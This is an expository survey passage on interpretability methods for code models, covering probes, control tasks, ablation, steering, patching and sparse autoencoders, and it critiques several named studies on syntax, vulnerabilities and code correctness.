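Suppose an explainer highlights `write_log` in `save_name`, but the line listed as vulnerable is the call to `strcpy`. The detector may have relied on `write_log`, perhaps because many vulnerable functions in its training data write to a log. Or it may have relied on `strcpy` and the explanation is wrong, for instance because deleting `write_log` left broken code. The list of vulnerable lines could also be wrong, especially if it comes from a patch that changed several places.

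We can test which of the first two possibilities is right by changing each part separately and querying the detector on each edited version. One edit repairs the flaw without changing `write_log`, and the other keeps the flaw but renames `write_log` wherever the program defines or calls it.

| After repairing the flaw | After renaming `write_log` | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Flag disappears | Flag stays | The explainer highlighted the wrong code |
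| Flag stays | Flag disappears | The explainer was right, and the detector relies on the name |
| Flag disappears | Flag disappears | The detector needs both, and the explainer found only one |
| Flag stays | Flag stays | Either one may be enough, or the detector relies on something else |

In the last case, the researcher should make both edits at once. If the flag then disappears, either feature alone was enough to trigger it, as with the second imaginary detector above. If the flag stays, the researcher has to look elsewhere in the function.

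Replacing `strcpy` with a safer function removes both the flaw and the word, so even a detector that only recognises the word would stop flagging the function. A better repair keeps `strcpy` and adds a line before it that returns if `name` has more than 23 characters. The reverse edit replaces `strcpy` with a loop that copies characters without any limit, which keeps the flaw and removes the word. A detector that has learned about unbounded copies should stop flagging the function after the length check is added but still flag the version with the loop, while a detector that has learned the word should do the opposite. Harmless edits of similar size elsewhere in the function serve as a control, because some detectors change their answer after almost any edit.

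A researcher can test an explainer separately from the detector it explains by building a detector that relies on a known feature. For example, the researcher can add an unusual variable name to every vulnerable function in a training set and to none of the safe ones, train a detector, and confirm that it flags functions when the name is added and stops when the name is removed. An explainer that fails to highlight the name is then certainly wrong. Highlighting it is weaker evidence that the explainer works, because a single conspicuous word is much easier to find than a relation between two buffer sizes.

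## Testing what internal representations encode

When Das and colleagues changed a number so that the copied data fitted in its buffer, four of their five detectors still flagged the code every time. This result doesn't show whether the detectors failed to encode the buffer's size or encoded it but didn't use it. A researcher can test whether the size is encoded by training a small model, called a probe, to predict the size of `buf` from a detector's internal representations.

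### How a probe works

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) used probes to test, among other things, whether code models encode which variables are in scope. Their examples were Java programs like this one.

```java
int x = 0;
if (x == 0) { int y = x; }
System.out.println(y);
```

The last line is an error, because `y` exists only inside the braces. Moving the print statement inside the braces would make it legal. The experiment has four steps:

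1. Insert print statements like this at random places in many programs, and work out from the language's rules whether the printed variable is in scope.
2. Freeze the code model, so that its weights no longer change. Run every program through it and save the numbers it computes for the printed variable at each layer.
3. For each layer, train a small classifier on some of the programs to predict the answer from those numbers.
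4. Measure the classifier's error on the remaining programs and compare it with a simple baseline.

Most probes are linear. If h is the list of numbers for a token, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and classifies the token as in scope when w · h + b is above zero. This works only if the property corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of these numbers. For CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter model, the probe was wrong in 1.4% of cases.

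### Distances in a syntax tree

A single yes/no property says little about a whole syntax tree. Hewitt and Manning designed a probe for tree structure in 2019, originally for English sentences. It learns a matrix B that turns each token's numbers into a new point, so that the squared distance between two points approximates the number of edges between the two tokens in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

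In the Python statement `if var1:`, the path from `if` to `var1` has two edges, one up to the node for the whole statement and one down to the variable. In `if var1 == var2:`, the comparison has its own node between the statement and `var1`, so the path has three edges. `var1` and `var2` are both attached to the comparison node, so they are two edges apart.

To construct points with exactly these squared distances, one can give each edge its own coordinate and give each token a 1 in the coordinate of every edge between it and the top of the tree.

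| Token | Statement to `if` | Statement to comparison | Comparison to `var1` | Comparison to `var2` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `var1` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `var2` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

`if` and `var1` differ by 1 in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, while `var1` and `var2` differ by 1 in two, so their squared distance is 2. The unsquared distances would not equal the sum of the edge lengths. Training searches for a single matrix B that, for every program in the training set, approximately produces this arrangement from the network's internal vectors.

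### Rebuilding the whole tree

Edge counts do not reveal node types, such as "comparison". In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022) presented a probe that recovers the complete tree, including the node types. Its matrix B is an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions in the network's space without stretching them and discards the others. They call the space of kept directions the "syntactic subspace".

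The probe looks only at neighbouring tokens and ranks the gaps between them by the height of the lowest tree node that contains both tokens, rather than by counting edges. A program first adds helper nodes to the tree so that no node has more than two children. The heights for `if var1 == var2:`, leaving out the block after the colon, are then as follows.

| Gap | `if` and `var1` | `var1` and `==` | `==` and `var2` | `var2` and `:` |
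|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

To rebuild the tree, the program first cuts the statement at the largest gap, which separates `if` from the rest. The next cut separates the colon, and the last two divide the comparison. Removing the helper nodes restores the original tree. Only the order of the heights matters, so the probe succeeds if the squared distances between neighbours' projected points are in the same order. The probe also learns a vector for each node type. Subtracting the point for `==` from the point for `var1` should give a vector similar to the one for "comparison".

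The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 pieces of code in each of three languages and tested it on 4,000 more. A predicted node counted as a match only if its type, first token and last token were all correct. The table shows F1 scores at each model's best layer, with a 128-dimensional subspace.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's token numbers before the first layer | 36% | 37% | 46% |
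| CodeBERT with random weights in its layers | 37% | 36% | 47% |
| CodeBERT | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75% | 72% | 82% |
| CodeT5 (encoder) | 70% | 67% | 78% |
| CodeBERTa | 67% | 65% | 78% |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 68% | 66% | 77% |

The first two rows are baselines. They show that a probe can get over a third of the nodes right from token identity alone, presumably because a token such as `if` usually begins the same kind of node. The trained models score 28 to 38 points higher than the random network, so training must have added information that helps reconstruct the tree.

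In the RoBERTa row, the lead over the random network is more than four fifths as large as CodeBERT's, even though RoBERTa learned from books and Wikipedia and so had little chance to learn the grammar of Go. RoBERTa probably supplies general information about which tokens belong together, and the probe learns from its 20,000 examples how to turn this information into a syntax tree. A high score therefore shows that a tree is easy to build from a network's numbers, but it is weaker evidence that the network represents the grammar.

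Scores peaked in the middle of most networks, at layer 4 or 5 of 12 for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and at layers 6 to 8 for CodeT5. CodeBERTa also peaked at layers 4 and 5, but these are near the end of its six layers.

The researchers also varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions. The probe worked best with 64 to 128 of the 768 available, so they concluded that syntax takes up only a small part of the models' capacity. The probe's design may partly explain this result, because its projection cannot stretch or shrink any direction. Adding dimensions therefore forces it to include information unrelated to syntax, which distorts the distances. A network could still spread syntax over more dimensions than the number that works best for this probe.

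### Data flow and control

A syntax tree doesn't show where a value comes from, so Troshin and Chirkova also used their linear probe to classify the data flow between pairs of tokens as "comes from", "computed from" or no link. In `n = strlen(name); copy(buf, name, n);`, the second `n` comes from the first, which is computed from `name`. The probe was wrong on about 16% of pairs for CodeT5 and 17% for PLBART, another model. GraphCodeBERT did best, but its developers had trained it to predict such links.

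The models did much worse when the probe had to tell correct solutions to a programming contest problem from wrong ones. The probe's error was about 23% to 25% for CodeT5 and PLBART, hardly better than a word-count baseline. Troshin and Chirkova concluded that code models encode syntax and variable use but little about what a program computes. However, 934 programs may have been too few for the probe to learn such a difficult property.

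They also probed PLBART after fine-tuning it for particular tasks. Fine-tuning for translation between programming languages removed almost none of the information, while fine-tuning for defect prediction and clone detection removed the most. They suggest the fine-tuned classifiers may rely on spurious features. This fits the evidence from the vulnerability datasets, although a classifier could also discard syntax because the task doesn't require it.

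Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, covered more kinds of relation. A repaired `save_name` shows three of them:

```c
if (strlen(name) > 23) return;
strcpy(buf, name);
write_log(buf);
```

The call to `strcpy` is control-dependent on the `if`, which determines whether it runs. The call to `write_log` is data-dependent on `strcpy`, because it uses what `strcpy` wrote. `write_log` also comes directly after `strcpy` in the control flow, which is the order of execution. The probe receives the representations of two pieces of code and predicts whether a given relation holds between them. It is a multi-layer network with a trainable component that weights the tokens, so it can learn much more by itself than a linear probe.

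The probes' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Probes for syntactic relations scored above 0.7 at several layers. CodeBERT's probes scored above 0.6 on control and data dependence, and every model's scores were lowest on control flow. A higher score on one task doesn't necessarily mean the models encode that relation better, because each task has its own examples and some unrelated pairs are easier to recognise than others. The comparison also included only trained models, so it doesn't show how well the probes would do on a random network, without learned representations.

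A later version of the study added CodeLlama, StarCoder and CodeT5+, three models from 2023. They had no clear advantage over the smaller models. Ma and colleagues think the newer models may encode the information in a form that is harder to extract. Architecture could also matter, since CodeLlama and StarCoder process code from left to right, so their representation of a token contains no information about the code after it.

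### Relations that seem to be missing

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) looked for relations that code models fail to encode. They used DirectProbe to avoid training a classifier. DirectProbe groups the representations into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label, then assigns held-out examples to these clusters and measures how often the label is right. The property is linearly encoded if there are as many clusters as labels, but not if there are more.

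Anand and colleagues took pairs containing a Python keyword and another token, and predicted how many edges, from 2 to 6, separated them in the abstract syntax tree. For the last layer of GraphCodeBERT, accuracy was 84% at distance 2 and 57% at distance 6, where guessing would give 20%. When the second token had to be an identifier, accuracy fell to 79% and 49%. They infer that code models do not adequately relate keywords to identifiers and so cannot distinguish `if var1:` from `if var1 == var2:`. They report the same gap in attention weights.

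The paper's results support this only in part. For GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeRL, accuracy averaged over the five distances is seven to ten points lower with identifiers. For the other five models in the table, the difference is about four points or less, and two of them do better with identifiers. The claim that models encode these relations non-linearly is also too general, because four of the eight models formed exactly five clusters for the five distances between keywords and identifiers.

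The data flow results show a clearer weakness. DirectProbe recognised 84% to 94% of the real links but only 57% to 71% of the unlinked pairs, so a high score on real links can occur alongside many false ones.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement over syntax comes partly from what each study measured. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado averaged over all the nodes in a tree, many of which are easy to predict, whereas Anand and colleagues singled out one kind of relation. An F1 score of 75% is compatible with many errors of the kind they found. Anand and colleagues also drew their main conclusions from the last layer, where syntax is often harder to recover than in the middle layers.

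No single layer is best for syntax. In Ma and colleagues' tests, layers 2 to 4 best showed whether two tokens belonged to the same small subtree, while later layers best showed the grammatical role of a single token, such as whether a bracket encloses a condition or a list of arguments. Troshin and Chirkova found most properties easiest to recover from layers 4 to 10.

When Troshin and Chirkova replaced the linear probe with a three-layer network, the results barely changed on seven tasks but improved considerably on data flow. A linear probe alone would therefore have understated what the models encode about data flow.

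Ma and colleagues object to distance probes altogether. In one example, CodeBERT's representations of two uses of the variable `a` in separate statements were closer together than those of `a` and `b` in the same condition, although `a` and `b` were closer in the tree. But they compared the full representations, which also reflect the variable's name. A distance probe learns the matrix B to remove such information, so the example does not refute it. Their stronger objection is that a parameter can be as many edges from a distant `return` as from the next parameter, so the number of edges is a poor measure of how closely two tokens are related.

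### Does the probe find the property or learn it?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a large enough probe might learn the property itself and use the network's activations only to identify the tokens. For instance, if `def` almost always has the same position in a syntax tree, a probe can memorise that position, and its high accuracy is then not evidence that the network encodes trees.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task, which checks whether a probe is memorising words. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, `strcpy` might always be labelled 7 and `buf` 3. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. If a probe is 95% accurate on the real property, that would be much better evidence that the network encodes the property if the probe scored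 60% on the control task than if it scored 93%.

A control task doesn't detect a probe that works out the property from context. Comparing the network with a randomly initialised one, as in AST-Probe, helps because the same probe has the same opportunity to learn from both. But a random network mixes the tokens arbitrarily, and the probe may benefit from any sensible mixture, so a network trained on plain text is a more demanding baseline. BERT, a text model, did worse than the code models on six of Troshin and Chirkova's eight tasks. Karmakar and Robbes found it competitive on some of their 15 tasks in *INSPECT* (2023), and their earlier study, *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021), found a surprisingly slim margin between code models and models with no knowledge of code.

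A smaller probe has less capacity to learn, but it may miss information that is present in a more complicated form. Even a simple probe can be fairly large. With 128 dimensions, AST-Probe's matrix has 98,304 weights, not counting the vectors for node types. Some researchers compare probes of two sizes. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) does this to test whether a network's internal representation at the end of a prompt predicts if the code it then writes will work and be secure.

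A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the property. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Maudslay and Cotterell showing that probes for syntax in natural language may not isolate syntax. Troshin and Chirkova ran a related test on code, replacing variable names with placeholders. This made little difference except when the task was to guess a name. On almost every other task, masking punctuation lowered performance the most, which suggests that much of the recoverable structure depends on brackets and separators.

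### Probing newer models for vulnerabilities

Most of the models in these studies have fewer than a billion parameters, and the newest are from 2023. Since 2025, researchers have turned to somewhat larger models and to security. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that probes can detect vulnerable code and work better on larger models, whereas model size gave little benefit in the studies of syntax.

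*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. The main dataset has 1,618 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C code. A linear probe was good at distinguishing types of flaw, such as buffer overflows and injection attacks, with a median AUC of 0.88. It was much worse at distinguishing vulnerable from repaired code, with a best AUC of 0.65.

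The result was quite different for versions of the same code. The researchers subtracted the average representation of the repaired versions from that of the vulnerable ones to get a direction in the network's representation space. In 87% to 88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its repair. Two invented pairs show that a direction can rank versions well and still be a poor classifier.

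| Position along the direction | Vulnerable | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Function from project A | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Function from project B | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in both pairs, but any cut-off that flags both vulnerable versions also flags a repaired one, because scores differ much more between projects than they do because of the flaw. Such a probe would be little help to someone who has only `save_name` and no repaired version to compare it with.

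Melo and colleagues say that the direction represents which version is riskier. It could also represent a property of patches, since a repair often adds a check, and repaired versions therefore tend to be longer and contain more conditions. The direction appears as early as layer 3 and then hardly changes until near the end of the network, as one might expect of a simple property like length. A direction learned from buffer overflows also ranked 84% of the information-leak pairs correctly, but that would also happen if both kinds of repair added checks. Melo and colleagues argue that comparing code within one language and one type of flaw serves the purpose of a control task. Those comparisons remove some confounders, but they do not measure what the probe can learn from the repairs themselves.

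One could test whether the direction tracks risk or added checks by adding a harmless check of similar length to the vulnerable version of each pair. The edited version should still score higher than the repair if the direction tracks risk, but most of the difference should disappear if it tracks added checks.

### Encoded information that goes unused

A network may encode a property without using it. For example, a vulnerability classifier could encode the size of `buf` at layer 5 and produce the same flag whatever the size is. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) argues that, in code reasoning, an external probe can recover an answer from a network's activations without showing that the remaining layers can do the same. Control tasks and random networks don't show whether the network uses the information, because they only test whether it is there.

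*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) compared linear probes with the models' own answers, using five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The study trained the probes on Python functions with four types of flaw, then tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probes ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases. When asked directly, the models gave both versions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of cases.

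Comparing the models' internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" removed most of these ties. Without examples in the prompt, this gave the right order in 34% to 50% of cases. When the models first wrote out their reasoning, they gave the right order in 45% to 58% of cases, and the probe's remaining advantage was statistically significant for only one of the five models. The probe also learned from a whole set of labelled pairs, while the prompts contained a few examples at most, so some of the information the models appeared not to use may have come from the probe's training. In preliminary runs on types of flaw found mainly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance, so the signal may not extend to code like `save_name`.

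Anand and colleagues also tested CodeRL, which generates better code than the version of CodeT5 it was built from. Its syntactic relations were no easier to recover, though. Either the improvement did not require these relations, or CodeRL represents them in a form that DirectProbe missed. A probe cannot show which explanation is right, because it only reads the network's numbers. To test whether the network uses those numbers, a researcher has to change them and see whether the output changes.

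## Changing internal activations to test causes

A researcher can pause a network partway through its layers, change some of its activations and let the remaining layers finish. If the output changes, the altered activations affected it. Ablation switches off part of the network, steering adds a direction to the activations, and patching copies in activations from a run on another input.

### Three formulas

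Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. Suppose the representation of `strcpy` at some layer is h = (2, 1), and a researcher associates the unit vector d = (0.6, 0.8) with unbounded copies. The amount of d in h is h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

To ablate a single neuron, the researcher sets its activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts however much of it is present:

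h′ = h − (h · d) d = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Steering adds the direction with a chosen strength α. With α = 3,

h′ = h + αd = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

Patching replaces the activation with the one from a source run:

h′ = h_source

For example, the researcher could run a vulnerability classifier on a version of `save_name` with a length check, record the representation of `strcpy`, and substitute it for the corresponding representation when the classifier runs on the original. If the classifier no longer flags the original, some difference between the two representations is enough to change its decision.

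### Patching arithmetic neurons

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used patching to find the neurons that Llama-3-8B needs for simple arithmetic written as symbols, word problems or Python code. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt with different numbers and measured the effect on the output:

effect = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

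Here r is the correct answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after patching. If patching lowers the probability of r from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of r′ from 0.1 to 0.3, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. Testing every neuron this way takes too many runs, so the researchers first estimated each effect as the change in activation multiplied by a gradient. They then measured the exact effect of the top 2,000 neurons in each layer by this estimate.

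Some neurons ranked highly in all three formats. Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model solved as code or as a word problem but failed as symbols, and copied those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. However, the successful run had the same numbers in its prompt, and the copied activations come from the second half of the network, where the answer forms. The copying may therefore have delivered the finished answer, which would not explain why the failed run did not compute it.

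### Steering type predictions

Python and TypeScript let programmers state a variable's type or leave it out. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) took real programs in which the model StarCoderBase correctly filled in a missing type. They renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits affects the correct answer. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

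To correct the errors, they calculated a steering vector for each layer ℓ from pairs of original programs x⁺ and edited programs x⁻:

t_ℓ = (1/N) Σ [ A_ℓ(x⁺) − A_ℓ(x⁻) ]

A_ℓ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and N is the number of pairs. They added the vectors at five adjacent layers and tested them on edited versions of other programs. The model got every test case wrong before steering, so the table shows the share that steering corrected in the 1-billion-parameter version.

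| Edit | Python, steering | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steering | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| All edits | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

Steering vectors computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python errors caused by renamed types, almost as many as vectors computed from Python. Lucchetti and Guha infer that the model uses one mechanism to predict types in both languages, and that steering reactivates this mechanism after an edit disables it.

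If the mechanism were general, steering should also help with renamed variables, but there it barely beat a random vector. The vectors may instead counteract the artificial names. Both languages went through the same renaming procedure, so a direction that represents the presence of odd type names would also transfer between them. The test set included no cases that the model already predicted correctly, so the experiment could not measure how many correct predictions steering would spoil.

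### Neurons for one programming language

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* describes an ablation study of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. To choose the neurons, the researchers gave each neuron n a score for each language L, averaged over code samples s:

PLS(n, L) = average of |aₙ(s)| × |∂Loss(s)/∂aₙ(s)|

Activation times gradient roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the activation fell to zero. The absolute values remove the sign, so a neuron that hinders the model can score as high as one that helps it. The researchers assigned a neuron to a language if its score for that language was in the top 1% and at least 1.5 times its score for any other language.

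They then set these neurons to zero and gave the models programming problems in five languages. The table shows the relative fall in the share of problems solved within three attempts. Every row except the last covers only the language the neurons belong to. The "random" columns show the effect of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama, chosen | Llama, random | Qwen, chosen | Qwen, random |
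|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 86% | 35% | 49% | 8% |
| Java | 44% | 4% rise | 48% | 6% |
| Python | 83% | 18% | 43% | 29% |
| Go | 88% | 5% | 94% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 43% | 2% | 19% | 4% |
| Active in all five | 100% | 54–77% | 100% | 49–69% |

The Go neurons in Llama are the best evidence of specialisation. Without these 315 neurons, about 0.02% of the total, the model solved 4% of the Go problems instead of 35%. Its Java score did not change, and its Python score fell by only 4%. The Python neurons are less specific, because zeroing them lowered the JavaScript score by 78%. Even the Go result doesn't show what the neurons compute, because a model that lost one piece of syntax needed in every Go function would fail nearly all the tests, even if it could still write the rest of the language correctly.

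Much of the total collapse in the last row may be general damage, although the researchers take it as confirmation that these neurons encode universal programming constructs. Zeroing the same number of random neurons already removed between half and three quarters of the models' performance. Choosing neurons with high scores in every language also favours those with large activations. Setting those to zero disturbs the later layers more than zeroing random neurons, many of which may have been nearly inactive.

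A test score of zero also doesn't show whether a model has forgotten how to program or just produces gibberish. To find out, the researchers could have checked whether the damaged models still wrote normal English. They could also have compared the chosen neurons with others of similar activation, or replaced activations with their averages, as Naganna and colleagues did in their ablations. Without such tests, the collapse is not evidence that the neurons have a function specific to programming.

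### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidate causes

Single neurons are awkward to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

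a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The main network's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder trains on its activations from a large corpus. Training reduces the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in a)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 for the first two features, or with a strength of 5 for the third alone. The loss is lower with the third feature because only one feature is used, but this solution could be wrong if the original network computed the first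 two features separately.

Training uses no labels, so a researcher has to work out what each feature represents from the inputs that activate it. A feature becomes a candidate cause of a behaviour if its activity differs between cases with and without that behaviour. This evidence is a correlation, as with a probe. The researcher can then use the feature's direction as d in an ablation or steering experiment.

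### Directions for correct and incorrect code

Tahimic and Cheng used this procedure to look for directions related to correctness in Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model. The model wrote solutions to problems from MBPP, a collection of 1,000 short Python tasks, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all three of the task's tests. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and converted them into features with ready-made autoencoders for all 26 layers. They discarded features that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text.

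They used half of the problems to choose features by two measures. For prediction, they took the features with the highest t-statistics, which compare a feature's average strength before correct and incorrect solutions, relative to its variation. For steering, they took those with the largest difference in how often they were active:

separation = (share of correct cases with the feature active) − (share of incorrect cases with it active)

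The best feature for steering towards correct code was in layer 16 and had a separation of 0.22. The researchers tested its effects on problems they had not used to select it.

The feature that predicted incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821, compared with 0.504 for the one that predicted correct code. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no equivalent representation of correctness. But the difference in scores mostly reflects how common errors are. The model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging every solution as incorrect would give an F1 score of 0.824.

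| What the feature detects | Share of solutions | F1 of the feature | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code, base model | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Correct code, base model | 29.9% | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Incorrect code, after instruction tuning | 61.6% | 0.772 | 0.762 |

If the test problems were about as hard as the whole collection, as the baselines assume, the error detector flagged about 98% of all solutions and would be of little use as an alarm. AUC, the measure of ranking used earlier, does not depend on how common errors are. It was about 0.6 for both features, so their signals are similarly weak. The detector's F1 score rose to 0.986 when the model chose its tokens more randomly, but flagging every solution would score the same if 97% of them were wrong.

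Steering had a measurable but mostly harmful effect. Adding the layer-16 direction at strength 29 repaired 4.04% of the incorrect solutions and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the same pass rate, 1,000 problems would yield about 28 repairs and 44 new failures. Some repairs were real improvements. For example, a function that had returned zero for every character now counted them. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the detector predicts an error, but a detector that flags nearly everything would rarely prevent steering from breaking correct solutions.

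Next, they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write the direction into the activations. This broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the direction represents correctness. The damaged model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the direction may help the model start writing code. Steering with the direction also raised mainly the probability of spaces, tabs and comment marks. The control feature came from layer 1 and did not distinguish correct from incorrect cases, so removing it may have disturbed the model less for unrelated reasons.

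The directions still had some effect after instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests. The same steering, without any adjustment, repaired 2.93% of incorrect solutions. The error detector's F1 score was only slightly higher than it would be if the detector flagged everything. So the tuned model still responds to the steering direction, whatever it represents, but this is weak evidence that a mechanism for correctness survived.

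### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, looked at how features affect each other rather than at single features. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the computation between a network block's input and output. For each line of code written by Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, their method builds an attribution graph. The nodes are input tokens, active features, possible output tokens and error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The weight of the edge from node i to a later node j is

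w = aᵢ × (vⱼᵀ J vᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of node i, vᵢ is the direction it writes, and vⱼ is the direction node j responds to. J describes how the layers between the two nodes transmit the signal, with the attention pattern held fixed. The weight therefore estimates how much i contributed to j in that run.

The method summarises each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the density of connections and the relative influence of the error terms. A set of decision trees then learns to predict from these statistics whether the line is wrong. The table shows AUC scores, including for classifiers trained on a different programming language.

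| Test language | Best baseline | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.59 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but they may be less useful than the comparison with the baselines suggests. The baselines measure the model's confidence or how its representations change between layers, and none is trained on labelled examples. A probe trained on the same labels might do as well without any graph. The scores for other languages are close to those of the best baselines, so they do not support the claim of shared, robust signals.

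GPT-4o labelled the lines, so the classifier learned to predict its judgement rather than test results. Even in Python, catching 95% of the incorrect lines would mean flagging 78% of the correct ones.

He and colleagues present one worked example as causal evidence. The model had written `high = mid` in a binary search, which can cause an infinite loop. When they set a feature they interpreted as "greedy matching" to zero, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. They mention other successful corrections but give no success rate. The binary search repair also doesn't test the classifier, which uses statistics of the whole graph rather than this feature.

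### Criticism of the features and the interventions

Sparse autoencoder features may not be stable. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random start. Tahimic and Cheng drew their conclusions from individual features in one set of autoencoders, and training another set could show whether equivalent features reappear.

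Another problem is absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A general feature for unsafe copying might stay inactive on `strcpy` because the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word. Ablating the general feature would then have no effect on `save_name`, even if the network represented the flaw.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and finds that simpler methods often compete well with sparse autoencoders. In one benchmark on controlling which language a model answers in, directions calculated directly from activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe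 when the property to predict is known, and see more value in sparse autoencoders for discovering features that nobody has specified in advance. The advice about probes applies to both correctness studies, since each had a known target.

An intervention can also mislead by altering more than the feature. If a researcher replaces an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, everything the autoencoder failed to capture disappears too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the difference between the new and old feature strengths:

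h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the old and new strengths, and D converts them into activations. Tahimic and Cheng's steering also adds a direction to the original activation, so this criticism does not apply to it.

Makelov and colleagues raise a subtler objection that does apply to steering and patching. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for vulnerable code and 0 for repaired code, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, although later layers would flag the code if this number were positive.

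| Run | First number | Second number | Flag from this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 1 | 0 | No |
| Repaired code | 0 | 0 | No |
| Repaired code after patching along the diagonal | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching along the diagonal transfers half of the first number's signal into the second, which produces a flag. The researcher might conclude that the direction explains how the network detects vulnerabilities, but the network never uses this route without the patch. Ablation, by contrast, can miss routes the network does use. If either of two routes is enough to produce a flag, removing only one has no effect, just as removing one of many duplicate training examples may change nothing.

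Barez and colleagues therefore propose three tests for a feature: whether removing it removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether changing it leaves unrelated behaviour intact. The layer-16 direction does well on the first test if the behaviour is defined as writing code, but badly on the second if it is defined as writing correct code. The Go neurons pass the first test and come fairly close to passing the third.

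### Why the network has the feature

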